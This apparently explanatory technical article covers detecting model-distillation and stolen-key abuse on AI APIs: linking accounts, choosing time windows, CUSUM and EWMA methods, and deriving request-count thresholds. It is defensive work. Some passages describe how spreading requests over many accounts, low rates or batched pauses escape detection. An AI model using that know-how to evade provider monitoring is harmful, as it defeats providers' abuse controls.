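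In its statement, as Xinhua reports it, the commerce ministry defends distillation as a technique but doesn't discuss fraudulent accounts or proxies. The agencies also said the companies probably acted with the Chinese government's awareness. SecureWorld points out that the advisory presents this as an inference and offers no direct evidence of state direction.

### Linking accounts

If one organisation sends requests through thousands of accounts, the provider can try to work out which accounts belong together and count their requests together. Accounts under common control often share features, and Anthropic's two reports mention several that exposed them.

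In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic found shared payment methods, identical traffic patterns and coordinated timing, which suggested that software was balancing the load across accounts. Anthropic also compared network addresses and request metadata (the information that accompanies a prompt), and in Moonshot's case the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Wording that recurs across accounts can also link them. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's software added the same instruction to each request.

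Each kind of evidence can fail. Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used virtual payment cards and disposable email addresses, so a search for shared cards might have found little. Timing is ambiguous because most offices in a time zone start work at about the same hour. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release, but many honest customers also try a new model on its first day.

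Accounts can also be linked for innocent reasons. Some ordinary gateway software, including one program that *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) cites, sends requests through several keys in turn. The keys would end up with nearly equal request counts, which is evidence of a common owner but not of abuse.

A simple method of linking has four steps:

1. Record the payment details, network addresses, client software and hourly request counts of each account.
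2. Link two accounts if they share something that unrelated customers rarely share.
3. Put accounts into one group if they are linked directly or through other accounts.
4. Add up the requests of each group, and compare the total with a threshold meant for groups.

If requests were added together for each group of accounts, the person who spread 5,000 prompts a day over five accounts would again have a total of 5,000. Xiaomi's 1,500 accounts would total about 20,000 requests a day instead of 13 per account, and Moonshot's relay would total about 30,000 instead of 6 per account.

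Adding accounts together also raises the totals for legitimate users. If a company gives fifty employees an account each and pays for them all with one card, it is correct to group those accounts. But if each employee sends 100 requests a day, the group sends 5,000. A threshold meant for single accounts would flag it, so groups need a threshold based on the traffic of other groups of about the same size.

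### How wrong links spread blame

The third step is risky because links form chains. If account A shares a payment card with B, and B shares a network address with C, then A and C end up in the same group even though they have nothing in common.

Even a small error rate can ruin the method. Comparing 24,000 accounts with one another involves about 288 million pairs. Suppose all the accounts are honest and unrelated, and the test wrongly links one pair in 10,000. That produces about 28,800 false links, or an average of 2.4 per account, since each link touches two accounts. In a random network, a large share of the accounts join into a single group once the average exceeds one link per account. At 2.4 links, the share is about 88 percent. The provider would treat roughly 21,000 unrelated accounts as one customer, whose combined request count would exceed almost any threshold.

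The error rate here would have to be well below one pair in 24,000 to keep unrelated accounts apart. Requiring two kinds of evidence greatly reduces false links if their errors are independent. If each kind wrongly links one pair in 1,000, both together wrongly link one pair in a million, which leaves 288 false links among all 24,000 accounts. In practice the errors are often related. For example, colleagues who share an office network also tend to keep the same hours, so address and timing can both wrongly link their accounts. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* lists such harmless coordination as a known source of error in detecting groups.

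Even when accounts are correctly linked, adding their requests together can implicate the wrong party. Anthropic describes a proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers, so not everyone who used the network was distilling. Some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a count for the whole pool would attribute other companies' traffic to Alibaba.

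Anthropic says it tries to attribute proxy traffic to a specific organisation instead of banning accounts one at a time. This makes sense when banned accounts are quickly replaced, as happened with Alibaba. However, a wrong attribution can affect every account in the group at once. A group's total is a good reason to investigate, but an analyst still needs evidence about each account before blaming its owner.

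No single provider has all the evidence. In their advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI say the accused companies spread their requests over several providers and cloud platforms, and over services that forward requests and automatically hide their origin. The agencies recommend correlating activity across all of these. SecureWorld notes that competing AI companies have no established mechanism for sharing information at that level, and that the advisory doesn't specify who would set one up. Sharing would probably reveal more campaigns, but if one provider wrongly links accounts, it could also spread that error to the others.

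Stolen keys make attribution even harder. Cornelißen recounts an unconfirmed case from November 2026, in which an anonymous poster on the forum Hacker News said Anthropic had accused the poster's company of distillation. The poster suspected the company's automated tests were the cause, while several commenters thought a leaked key was more likely. If they were right, somebody else sent the traffic through the company's account. Cornelißen adds that Anthropic's commercial terms make customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, so a customer in that position would need its own logs, ideally with a separate key for each program, to show which requests it did not send.

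## How long to count: choosing the time window

A request count is hard to interpret without a time period. A thief who sends 2,000 requests in ten minutes stands out in a five-minute count but may go unnoticed in a monthly total. Somebody who adds 50 requests a day shows up only in a total that covers weeks. Elastic's heavy-use query for Bedrock has no time condition. Its threshold of more than 10 requests applies to whatever period the rule's schedule sets, so changing that period from an hour to a day would flag many more users without any edit to the query.

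### Ways of counting over time

The simplest method divides time into fixed blocks, such as calendar days. The system counts each account's requests and resets the count to zero when a new block starts. A burst that crosses the boundary is therefore split between two counts, as happened at midnight with the two sets of 1,900 requests in the earlier example. In an extreme case from the documentation for PyCurb, which is rate-limiting software, a client sends 200 requests within about two milliseconds, half on each side of the boundary, without exceeding a limit of 100 a minute. Fixed blocks are still common because they are simple and take very little memory, according to Apache APISIX's *API Gateway Rate Limiting*.

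Short blocks split more bursts than long ones. If bursts start at random times, hourly blocks split a 30-minute burst half the time, while daily blocks split it one time in 48.

A sliding window always covers the most recent hour or day. To count exactly, the system stores the time of every request, deletes the times that have become too old, and counts the rest. That takes a lot of memory for busy accounts, so some systems estimate the count from two block totals:

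estimate = current block + previous block × share of the previous block still inside the window

Upstash, a company that sells hosted databases, points out that this estimate assumes requests were spread evenly over the previous block. Suppose an account sends 1,900 requests just after midnight on Monday, none for the rest of that day, and 700 more between midnight and 6 a.m. on Tuesday. At 6 a.m., three-quarters of Monday is inside a 24-hour window, so the estimate is 700 + 1,900 × 0.75 = 2,125. The true count is 700, so a threshold of 2,000 would produce a false alert.

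A token bucket uses an allowance instead of a time window. Each token is a permit to send one request, unrelated to the tokens that models process. As Upstash describes it, the bucket holds a maximum number of tokens and refills at a constant rate. Each request removes one token, and the system rejects requests while the bucket is empty. A detection rule would let those requests through and raise an alert.

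With a capacity of 500 and a refill of 100 an hour, an account can send 90 requests an hour indefinitely. An account that sends 150 an hour uses 50 more than it gets back, so it empties a full bucket in ten hours. One that sends 600 in a minute empties it within that minute. The same two settings can therefore detect both a sudden burst and a long, moderate excess.

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) has no cut-off either. At the end of each period, the system updates a single number:

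new average = λ × latest count + (1 − λ) × old average

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and at λ = 1 only the latest count matters. With λ = 0.25, if an account that has averaged 100 requests an hour sends 200 in one hour, its weighted average rises to 125, then drops to about 119 after another hour at 100. Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* shows that the weight of each count shrinks exponentially as it ages.

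According to the documentation for SAS, a statistics package, an EWMA and a plain moving average can have the same long-run limits if the weight matches the window length. For a window of *w* periods, the matching weight is λ = 2 ÷ (*w* + 1), so a 24-hour window counted hourly corresponds to λ = 0.08. The newest hour then has a weight of 8 percent, compared with about 4 percent in the plain average. A burst therefore counts about twice as much at first, then fades gradually instead of dropping out all at once a day later.

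(A window can also be a fixed number of requests, such as an account's last 500 prompts, which is more useful for measuring the prompts themselves.)

### How far back to look, and how often

A scheduled rule has a look-back period, which is the time window, and an interval between runs. In Microsoft Sentinel, a product for searching security logs, each can be from 5 minutes to 14 days. The interval can't be longer than the look-back period, because the rule would then miss some requests. A 30-day count exceeds the 14-day maximum, so it needs another source, such as a running total that another program updates.

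An example in Elastic's *Schedule and lookback in the experimental alerting system* searches the last five minutes once a minute, so that a burst straddling two runs is "never missed". This is true of bursts of up to four minutes, because a burst no longer than the window minus the interval will always fall entirely within at least one run's window. A longer burst can still trigger an alert if enough of it falls inside one window.

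Overlapping windows, like those in Elastic's heavy-use rule, have the drawback of repeated alerts because several runs count the same requests. In *Unable to suppress duplicate alerts*, a post on Elastic's forum, KraLot described a rule that ran every 5 minutes with an extra look-back of 8 hours and repeated its alerts at every run. With those settings, about 97 runs would count the same burst.

A reply on the forum said this shouldn't happen, because the software removes duplicates. According to Elastic's *How alerts are generated*, each alert gets an ID calculated from the rule and the log entry behind it, and the software drops any alert whose ID already exists. That works when one log entry causes one alert, but a count combines many entries and changes from run to run, so this check may miss repeats.

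Late-arriving logs make overlapping windows hard to avoid. Microsoft's *Handle ingestion delay in scheduled analytics rules* describes a rule that runs every five minutes and searches the last five minutes of logs, which take two minutes to arrive. The rule misses events from the last two minutes of each window because they arrive after it has run and are too old for the next run. Extending the look-back to seven minutes recovers these events but picks up others twice. Microsoft solves this by also requiring that the entry arrived within the last five minutes, which assigns each entry to exactly one run.

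That solves the problem for a rule that reacts to single events, but it makes a counting rule use fixed blocks again, based on arrival time instead of request time, so a burst can still be split between two blocks.

Counting rules probably work better with overlapping windows and some way to merge repeated alerts. Elastic's software can group alerts by a field such as the user and record how many events each alert covers. Microsoft lets a customer pause a rule for up to 24 hours after an alert, but the pause applies to every account, so an alert about one account could leave a stolen key on another unnoticed for a day.

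### What a longer window gains

Suppose an account normally sends *r* requests an hour, at random and independently of one another, and abuse adds *d* an hour. Over *T* hours, normal traffic averages *rT* requests. When requests arrive in this way (a Poisson process), the standard deviation of the count is the square root of its mean, √(*rT*). The abuse adds *dT*. The signal is the number of standard deviations by which the abuse raises the count:

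signal = *dT* ÷ √(*rT*) = *d* × √(*T* ÷ *r*)

Doubling the window doubles the number of abusive requests counted but multiplies the noise by only 1.41. If an account normally sends 100 requests an hour (*r*) and abuse adds 20 (*d*), the added requests are 2 times the noise after one hour and 9.8 times after 24. An hour with 120 requests is not unusual for this account, but a day with 2,880 instead of 2,400 is very unlikely by chance.

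Rearranging the formula shows that a signal of *m* standard deviations needs a window of *m*²*r* ÷ *d*² hours, so halving the rate of abuse quadruples the window. Abuse that adds 100 requests an hour takes about 5 minutes to reach three standard deviations, while abuse that adds 20 takes 2.25 hours and abuse that adds 10 takes 9 hours.

Real requests are less evenly spread than this. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) studied 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users of a platform that hosts thousands of models. About half the gaps between a user's successive requests to the same model were no longer than a tenth of a second, and about 80 percent were no longer than ten seconds. *FineServe* (2026), another study of model traffic, found that modelling the gaps between requests was not enough to reproduce short bursts. Reproducing them also required a negative binomial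 distribution for the request counts, which allows more variation than a Poisson process does.

If requests arrive in clusters of *b*, the noise is √*b* times larger. The coding tasks that Zhu and colleagues recorded averaged 8.8 model calls. If all of an account's traffic came in clusters of that size, the signal after 24 hours would fall from 9.8 to 3.3, and clusters of varying size would reduce it further. A longer window would still average out this noise, but it would have to be 8.8 times as long to give the same signal.

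### Why the normal level has to be stable

An account's normal level also changes over time, for instance when a company launches a product or its staff go on holiday. Suppose the level varies around *r* with a standard deviation of *k* × *r*, and stays the same throughout any one window. This variation adds *krT* to the noise, which grows as fast as the abuse does:

signal = *dT* ÷ √(*rT* + (*krT*)²)

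As the window gets longer, the *rT* term matters less, and the signal approaches *d* ÷ (*kr*). If the level typically varies by 30 percent (*k* = 0.3), the limit is 20 ÷ 30, or about 0.67 standard deviations.

| Window | Signal, stable level | Signal, *k* = 0.05 | Signal, *k* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| 1 hour | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.63 |
| 24 hours | 9.8 | 3.7 | 0.67 |
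| 30 days | 54 | 4.0 | 0.67 |

Making the window much longer than 1 ÷ (*k*²*r*) hours improves detection very little, where *r* is the account's average number of requests per hour and *k* is the fraction by which that level varies. For an account averaging 100 requests an hour, this works out to four hours if the level varies by 5 percent and less than seven minutes if it varies by 30 percent. In the second case, 20 extra requests an hour can't be detected with any window.

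The formula gives too low a limit if the level changes quickly. If an account had a new, unrelated level every day, a 30-day window would average thirty of them, and the limit would rise from 0.67 to about 3.7. But Nixon and colleagues found that in many models' traffic, busy and quiet periods both tended to persist. Total daily volume also rose until late summer and fall 2025, then declined into early 2026. These findings concern models and the whole platform, but individual accounts could easily behave the same way.

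Lengthening the window stops helping sooner when a single threshold applies to all customers, because customers differ from one another far more than most accounts differ from their own past. Nixon and colleagues found that most users sent relatively few requests while a small number sent a great many. If accounts average 100 requests an hour with a standard deviation of 300, an average account has to add 900 an hour to be three standard deviations above the mean, whether the window is a day or a month. Long windows are therefore most useful for comparing an account with its own history.

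### Days, nights and weekends

Some variation in traffic is predictable, so a rule can allow for it. On the platform Nixon and colleagues studied, traffic was highest in the afternoon and evening, UTC, especially on weekdays. *ServeGen* (2025), which measured request rates in 5-minute windows, also found afternoon peaks and sharp drops in the early morning. It found that the swings could be extreme for a coding workload.

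If an office sends 226 requests an hour for ten working hours and 10 an hour for the other fourteen, its average is 100 an hour. An hourly threshold of 130 (three standard deviations above that average) then raises an alert in every working hour. A thief who adds 60 requests an hour at night brings the count to 70, seven times the normal night rate but well below the threshold. Compared only with other nights, a count of 70 is 19 standard deviations above average.

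One way to deal with cycles is to use a window that contains only whole cycles. Any 24-hour window includes one day and one night, and any 7-day window includes one weekend. A 30-day window contains between 8 and 10 weekend days, depending on the day it starts. An account that sends 2,400 requests every weekday and none at weekends would total between 48,000 and 52,800 in a 30-day window, but always 48,000 in a 28-day window.

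A rule can also compare each hour with the same hour on earlier days or in earlier weeks. This allows short windows but requires a lot of history. Eight weeks of logs contain only eight Tuesdays at 3 a.m., so it may be better to group all weekday nights together.

Same-hour comparisons also work only if the account's activity repeats from day to day. *Prism* (2025) compared each model's request rate on consecutive days, using traces from model-hosting companies and a public evaluation site, and found the rate at a given time highly unpredictable. This is consistent with the daily cycles in the other studies, because a total over many users can be regular even when its parts aren't. Same-hour comparisons suit a company that runs the same job every night better than a developer who starts agents at odd hours.

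### Adding up the excess with CUSUM

To choose a window, an analyst has to guess how fast the abuse will be. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a method from factory quality control, makes the guess less critical by adding up the excess for as long as it continues. After each period the system calculates:

new sum = old sum + latest count − normal level − allowance, or zero if the result is negative

It raises an alert when the sum passes an alarm level. The allowance keeps small random excesses from building up. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting the allowance at half the increase you want to detect, which gives the shortest delay for a given rate of false alarms.

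If an account averages 100 requests an hour and the expected increase is 20, the allowance is 10, so the system subtracts 110 from each hour's count. The example below uses invented counts and an alarm level of 30.

| Hour | Requests | Requests minus 110 | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | −13 | 0 |
| 2 | 112 | +2 | 2 |
| 3 | 104 | −6 | 0 |
| 4 | 95 | −15 | 0 |
| 5 (abuse begins) | 118 | +8 | 8 |
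| 6 | 127 | +17 | 25 |
| 7 | 113 | +3 | 28 |
| 8 | 124 | +14 | 42 |

The alert comes at the end of hour 8, although no single hour reached 130. The sum was last at zero in hour 4, so the abuse probably began in hour 5. To estimate the current rate, the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* divides the sum by the number of hours since it was last at zero and adds back the 110. Here that gives 42 ÷ 4 + 110, or 120.5 requests an hour.

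A table in *XCHART Statement*, a page from the SAS manual, gives the average time these settings take to raise an alarm. If the counts are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, a false alarm occurs about once in 1,963 hours (82 days), and an increase of 20 requests an hour is detected in 3.75 hours on average. A threshold applied to each hour separately would have to be about 133 requests to give the same rate of false alarms, and would take about ten hours to detect the same increase.

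A rule that checks the total once at the end of each calendar day is slower still. Its threshold, three standard deviations above normal, is about 2,547 requests. Abuse that adds 20 requests an hour must run for more than seven hours before midnight to exceed that threshold; otherwise the alert comes a day later. If the abuse starts at a random time, the average delay is about 19 hours.

The daily rule has fewer false alarms, about one every two years. But raising the CUSUM's alarm level from 30 to 35 lengthens the gap between false alarms from 82 days to 223 and adds only half an hour to the detection delay. If that trend continues, an alarm level of about 41 would match the daily rule's false-alarm rate and detect the abuse in roughly five hours.

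CUSUM loses its advantage when the abuse is heavy. The next table converts average delays from *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* to the same account. This CUSUM has an allowance of 5 and an alarm level of 50, and the EWMA has λ = 0.4. All three methods also test for drops in traffic.

| Extra requests an hour | Single-hour threshold | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (hours between false alarms) | 370 | 465 | 370 |
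| 5 | 155 hours | 38 hours | 58 hours |
| 10 | 44 hours | 10 hours | 13 hours |
| 20 | 6.3 hours | 4.0 hours | 3.4 hours |
| 30 | 2.0 hours | 2.6 hours | 2.0 hours |
| 50 | 1.0 hours | 1.7 hours | 1.1 hours |

According to the chapter, people often run a CUSUM and a single-period threshold together for this reason, and the EWMA is a possible compromise. The chapter also describes restarting the sum at half the alarm level, which is useful for a customer who has just dealt with a stolen key. This cuts the delay in detecting 10 extra requests an hour from 10.4 hours to 6.35, while the time between false alarms falls only from 465 hours to 430.

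These figures depend on a stable, accurately known normal level. If the office has a busy week and sends 130 requests an hour, the CUSUM with an alarm level of 30 will raise an alert in about two hours, because it detects any lasting increase, whatever the cause. Errors in the baseline can also cause false alarms. In one of the chapter's examples, with a baseline of 100 observations (about four days of hourly counts), the EWMA's limits had to widen from 2.94 to 3.38 standard deviations to give a 90 percent chance of achieving the intended false alarm rate.

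A token bucket that holds 30 tokens and refills at 110 an hour does nearly the same calculation as the hourly CUSUM, but it updates continuously. Thirty-five requests in one minute would empty the bucket, while the CUSUM would not count them until the end of the hour.

### Running several windows together

With a sliding window and a threshold three standard deviations above normal, steady abuse takes about 3√(*rT*) ÷ *d* hours to push the count over the threshold. The table shows these times for a stable account that normally sends 100 requests an hour. A dash means the abuse never raises the average count to the threshold.

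| Extra requests an hour | 5-minute window | 1-hour window | 1-day window | 30-day window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 31 seconds | 2 minutes | 9 minutes | 48 minutes |
| 200 | 3 minutes | 9 minutes | 44 minutes | 4 hours |
| 20 | – | – | 7 hours | 40 hours |
| 2 | – | – | – | 17 days |

No single time window suits every case. A 5-minute window suits a crude wallet attack, an agent stuck in a loop or a script that probes for weaknesses, where a delay of minutes can be expensive. An hour suits a stolen key in heavy use. A day suits steady collection of training data, and also evens out the difference between daytime and nighttime traffic. Thirty days suits slow resale of a key, or a subscriber whose usage far exceeds the monthly fee.

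The 17-day figure in the bottom row is the least reliable. If the account's normal level varies by even 5 percent, two extra requests an hour can't produce a signal above 0.4, however long the window. A longer window also can't expose the accounts in Moonshot's relay, which would each send only about 180 requests in a month at their average rate.

Engineers who watch for service failures have combined time windows of different lengths for years. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* sets an allowance for the number of errors a service may have in 30 days. It recommends calling an engineer if the service uses 2 percent of that allowance in one hour or 5 percent in six hours, and filing an ordinary ticket if it uses 10 percent in three days.

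A customer with a monthly model budget of $10,000 could use the first two thresholds and send an urgent alert at $200 in an hour or $500 in six hours. The third threshold is unsuitable because 10 percent in three days is exactly the pace that uses up the budget in a 30-day month, and the customer may well intend to spend all of it.

Google also pairs each long window with a short one, about a twelfth as long, and alerts only when both exceed the threshold. In its example, the one-hour average stays too high for an hour after the errors stop, but the 5-minute average drops within five minutes and ends the alert. This is a sensible way to decide whether to wake somebody about a wallet attack, but a poor way to decide whether to investigate distillation, because the collector keeps the responses after the burst ends.

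A fast burst can exceed the threshold in every window at once, so Google recommends suppressing the extra alerts. One alert per account, listing all the windows involved, would give an analyst more information than four separate alerts. Each window also adds its own false alarms, which is a reason to keep the number of windows small.

Google advises against replacing a long window with a rule that a short-window rate must stay high for some time before the alert goes off, because the timer restarts whenever the rate dips. In Google's example, a service that fails completely for five minutes out of every ten never triggers a rule that waits for ten bad minutes in a row. A program that sends requests in batches with pauses could also go undetected, even if nobody designed it to evade detection.

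## How many requests are too many: deriving the count threshold

Honest customers should rarely reach the threshold, so it has to be based on records of honest traffic. In those records, request counts differ enormously between customers and vary from hour to hour much more than the simplest statistical model predicts.

### What normal traffic looks like

*ServeGen* covers 3.54 billion requests to Alibaba's model-hosting service over four months. For one small model, it breaks down 48 hours of traffic by client, meaning an end user or an application such as a chatbot. Of 2,412 clients, the busiest 29 sent 90 percent of the requests. On average, each of those 29 sent about 740 times as many requests as each of the others.

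That model received 767 million requests in a month. If the 48 hours were typical, the busy clients averaged about 790,000 requests a day and the other clients about 1,070. A single threshold of 2,000 requests a day would be far too low for the busy clients, though reasonable for the others.

The pattern was similar for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The top 10 of its 25,913 clients, or 0.04 percent, sent half the requests, though *ServeGen* describes this as less skewed.

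Nixon and colleagues published a year of traffic in which users averaged about 19,400 requests each, or 53 a day. They suggest that the busiest users, who also called many different models, may be automated applications, proxy services or agents. The accounts with the highest counts may therefore often be connectors, and we can infer little about any one person from a connector's total.

A threshold learned from chat users would also suit API customers badly. In *BurstGPT*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) recorded 10.31 million requests over 213 days from a regional provider that used Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service and had more than 3,000 users. Chat traffic rose in working hours and fell at night and on weekends, while API traffic came in dense, irregular bursts that may have been automated.

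Few public datasets help set a threshold for each account. According to *AGFT* (2025), Microsoft's 2023 and 2024 Azure traces record the time, input tokens and output tokens of each request. They have no account identifier, so a thousand requests could have come from one customer or from a thousand. The trace from Nixon and colleagues includes anonymised user identifiers, which makes it a better starting point for a company without its own logs.

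### Why a Poisson model sets the threshold too low

The previous section's formulas start from a Poisson process, where the standard deviation is the square root of the mean. An Azure trace analysed in *JS$^2$* (2026) averaged 152 requests a minute, with 632 in the busiest minute. A Poisson process with that average has a standard deviation of 12.3, so the peak was 39 standard deviations above the mean. A much smoother trace from Alibaba's Bailian service averaged 359 requests a minute and peaked at 488, still 6.8 standard deviations above the mean.

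Both traces add up many customers. Single accounts are probably even more erratic, because independent ups and downs partly cancel out in a total.

Suppose an account averages 100 requests an hour, and the provider wants a threshold that it exceeds in only one hour out of 1,000. That threshold is the 99.9th percentile of its hourly counts. On a bell curve, the 99.9th percentile is 3.09 standard deviations above the mean, so the Poisson estimate is:

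100 + 3.09 × √100 ≈ 131

The exact Poisson value is 132.

A negative binomial distribution also lets the account's underlying rate vary from hour to hour. Its variance is:

variance = mean + mean² ÷ dispersion parameter

With a dispersion parameter of 4, the variance is 100 + 10,000 ÷ 4 = 2,600, and the standard deviation is 51 instead of 10. The bell-curve shortcut now gives 258, which is too low because the distribution has a long upper tail. The documentation for JMP, a statistics package, describes a better approximation based on the chi-square distribution:

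1. Divide twice the mean by 1 + mean ÷ dispersion parameter. This gives the degrees of freedom: 200 ÷ 26 = 7.7.
2. Look up the 99.9th percentile of a chi-square distribution with 7.7 degrees of freedom, which is about 25.6.
3. Multiply by half of 26. The result is about 332.

The exact value is 331, two and a half times the Poisson threshold. (JMP writes the dispersion parameter the other way up, as 0.25 instead of 4, so it is worth checking which form a program expects.)

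If the provider set the threshold at 132 for this account, the count would exceed it in about 23 percent of hours. That would produce about 165 false alerts in a 30-day month, whereas the provider expected fewer than one.

The dispersion parameter can be estimated from logs by rearranging the variance formula:

dispersion parameter = mean² ÷ (variance − mean)

If the variance is close to the mean, the Poisson model is good enough. *ServeGen* found that the Poisson model fitted overall traffic to reasoning models quite well. For other language models, the best-fitting distribution varied, and traffic to one large model was bursty for two days and then became steadier. The daily cycle also adds to the variance, so the calculation should compare similar hours.

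*Adaptive Thresholds* (2006) applies the same distribution to counts of network events. It converts each count into a p-value, the probability of a count at least that high given the trend and the time of day. This makes counts from busy afternoons and quiet nights comparable, and a control chart (such as CUSUM) can then track the p-values. Tracking them this way produced fewer false alarms and detected long-lasting changes sooner than testing each count separately.

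### One threshold for every account

The simplest method is to set a fixed threshold, such as the 500 calls an hour in Elastic's rule. This applies to a new account from its first request. A growing account triggers no alerts until it passes the threshold, and then may trigger one in every window. A steady heavy user triggers alerts constantly.

A provider can base the threshold on data by sorting accounts by daily request count and choosing, for example, the 99th percentile. Among the 2,412 clients in *ServeGen*, this would flag 24, all of them among the 29 that sent 90 percent of the requests. If the provider recalculates the percentile every day, it flags about 1 percent of accounts, however many are abusive.

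Another option is to measure how far an account is from a typical one. The mean and standard deviation work poorly for this because a single huge account distorts both. Suppose nine accounts send 40, 60, 80, 90, 100, 120, 150, 200 and 50,000 requests a day. The mean is about 5,650, and the largest account is only 2.67 standard deviations above it. No value in a set of nine can be further above the mean than that (the same limit affects Splunk's rule), so a threshold of three standard deviations would never trigger an alert.

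A robust score replaces the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD):

1. Find the median count, which is 100.
2. Find how far each account is from the median: 60, 40, 20, 10, 0, 20, 50, 100 and 49,900.
3. Find the median of those distances. This is the MAD, here 40.
4. Multiply the MAD by 1.48, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation on a bell curve. The result is about 59.
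5. Divide each account's distance above the median by 59.

The account with 200 requests scores 1.7 and the one with 50,000 scores about 840. A common cut-off is 3.5, which puts the threshold at about 308 requests.

This threshold is too low for very skewed traffic. If the logarithms of the counts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 (so that one standard deviation multiplies the count by about 7), a cut-off of 3.5 flags about 19 percent of accounts. Calculating the score from the logarithms instead of the raw counts flags about 0.02 percent, and in the example with nine accounts it raises the threshold from 308 to about 820.

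The score also fails when more than half the counts are zero, because the median and the MAD are then both zero. This happens with hourly counts for an office that is idle 14 hours a day. Analysts can leave out idle hours or set a minimum for the MAD.

Logarithms and medians make the threshold more stable, but a customer who honestly sends 50,000 requests a day will exceed it every day.

### Comparing an account with its own history

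A threshold based on each account's own past usage accounts for differences in customers' normal volume. A customer who always sends 50,000 requests a day doesn't trigger it, but a small customer whose stolen key suddenly sends 2,000 does. This threshold can't detect an account that was abusive from the start, and a new account has no threshold until it has built up some history.

Growing accounts can also trigger false alerts. If an account grows by 5 percent a week, its average over the last 30 days is close to its daily count from about two weeks ago, so growth alone puts today's count about 11 percent above the average. A rule that alerts at 10 percent above average would flag this account almost every day. Fitting a trend fixes most of this. Averaging over fewer days does too, but it also lets abusive traffic raise the baseline faster.

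Even established heavy users vary a lot in request rate. *ServeGen* found that the top clients were stable in almost everything else, and their average prompt and response lengths changed much less. For such accounts, a sudden change in prompt length might reveal a stolen key sooner than a rise in requests would.

A month of data is also too little for an extreme percentile. Thirty days of hourly counts give 720 values, and on average only 0.72 of them lie above the true 99.9th percentile. The probability that none do is:

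0.999^720 ≈ 0.49

About half the time, then, the account's busiest hour of the month is below the percentile the provider wants to estimate. The provider would need 10,000 hours of data, or nearly 14 months, to expect ten hours above that percentile, and few accounts stay the same for that long.

The provider could still set the threshold at the request count of the busiest hour in a month. For the account that averages 100 requests an hour with a dispersion parameter of 4, that count falls between about 284 and 414 in nine months out of ten, assuming the month's 720 hours are independent. A threshold of 284 would cause about three false alerts a month, and a threshold of 414 would cause one every year or two.

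Fitting a negative binomial distribution uses all 720 values instead of only the highest. If the counts follow that distribution, the estimated percentile falls between roughly 310 and 350 in nine months out of ten. Real hourly counts aren't independent, because busy periods tend to persist, so both ranges are too narrow.

The provider can also use data from other accounts by dividing each hourly count by that account's average and pooling the ratios across accounts. In a 30-day month, 200 accounts produce 144,000 ratios, of which 144 lie above the 99.9th percentile. If that percentile is 3.3, an account that averages 100 requests an hour gets a threshold of 330, and one that averages 1,000 gets 3,300. The accounts should be of similar size, since small accounts usually vary more relative to their average.

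### How extreme the percentile should be

A threshold that each account exceeds only once in 1,000 hours can still produce many false alerts. A provider that checks 10,000 accounts every hour makes 240,000 comparisons a day, so it would get about 240 alerts a day even if every customer were honest.

A provider can set the threshold according to how many alerts its analysts can review. If they can review 20 a day and the provider monitors 240,000 account-hours a day, an honest account should exceed the threshold only once in 240,000 ÷ 20 = 12,000 hours. For the account in the example, this raises the threshold from 331 requests to 409. That increase of about a quarter cuts the expected false alerts by a factor of twelve.

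*Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* (2017) tested this approach on 2,492 detectors that watched traffic from 1,246 network addresses. Fixed p-value thresholds of 0.02 and 0.003 produced about 50 and 14 alerts a minute, and the calculation showed that they were about 100 and 10 times too loose. Thresholds that adapted to an alert budget produced 0.43 alerts a minute. They still raised nearly 50 at the start of an attack, but they detected a smaller share of the malicious activity overall, with lower precision.

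### Peer groups and blended baselines

For accounts with little history, analysts can use the behaviour of a peer group instead. The review *Bayesian Models Applied to Cyber Security Anomaly Detection Problems* (2020) explains that people with similar roles in an organisation use computers in similar ways, so analysts can compare a new user with colleagues from the first day.

A model provider could group customers by plan, account age or declared use. It could also group them by typical prompt and response length. These lengths are in the logs, and *ServeGen* found them fairly stable for large clients. The provider would then test only the request count. An email-sorting service, with short prompts and one-word answers, would be compared with other classification services instead of with programmers.

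Grouping doesn't always protect heavy users. A steady customer who sends 50,000 requests a day still stands out if everyone else in the group sends 500, and a growing account stands out until the provider moves it to a group of larger accounts. Comparing an account with its peers also works poorly if many of them are abusive, which could happen in a group of newly opened accounts.

A blend starts from the peer group's average and shifts towards the account's own as history builds up:

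blended average = (*n* × own average + *m* × peer average) ÷ (*n* + *m*)

Here *n* is the number of days of history the account has, and *m* is the weight given to the peer average, measured in days of history. A sensible value for *m* is the variance of one account's daily counts divided by the variance between accounts' averages.

Suppose accounts in a group average 500 requests a day, with a standard deviation of 500 between accounts' averages and 1,500 between a single account's daily counts. Then *m* = 1,500² ÷ 500² = 9. A new customer who averages 2,000 requests a day has a blended average of 650 after one day, 1,250 after nine and about 1,650 after thirty.

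The value of *m* shrinks as customers differ more from one another. Across a whole customer base as uneven as Alibaba's, *m* would be close to zero and the peer average would be almost useless. Blending helps only when the groups contain similar accounts.

*Peer-group Behaviour Analytics of Windows Authentications Events Using Hierarchical Bayesian Modelling* (2022) tests a more elaborate version on logins at a large company. It groups users by their login patterns, then fits a hierarchical model to hourly counts, so that each user's estimate draws on the group's. It reports fewer alerts on the company's real data. However, logins may vary less than language-model requests, and the paper's model assumes Poisson counts, which would probably be a mistake for an API.

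| Method | New account | Growing account | Steady heavy user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | Covered from the first request | No alerts until it passes the number, then frequent ones | Constant alerts |
| Percentile of all accounts | Covered from the first day | Alerts once it outgrows most customers | Constant alerts |
| Robust score across all accounts | Covered from the first day | Alerts once it is far above the median | Constant alerts |
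| Own history | No threshold at first | Repeated alerts if the baseline lags | Few alerts |
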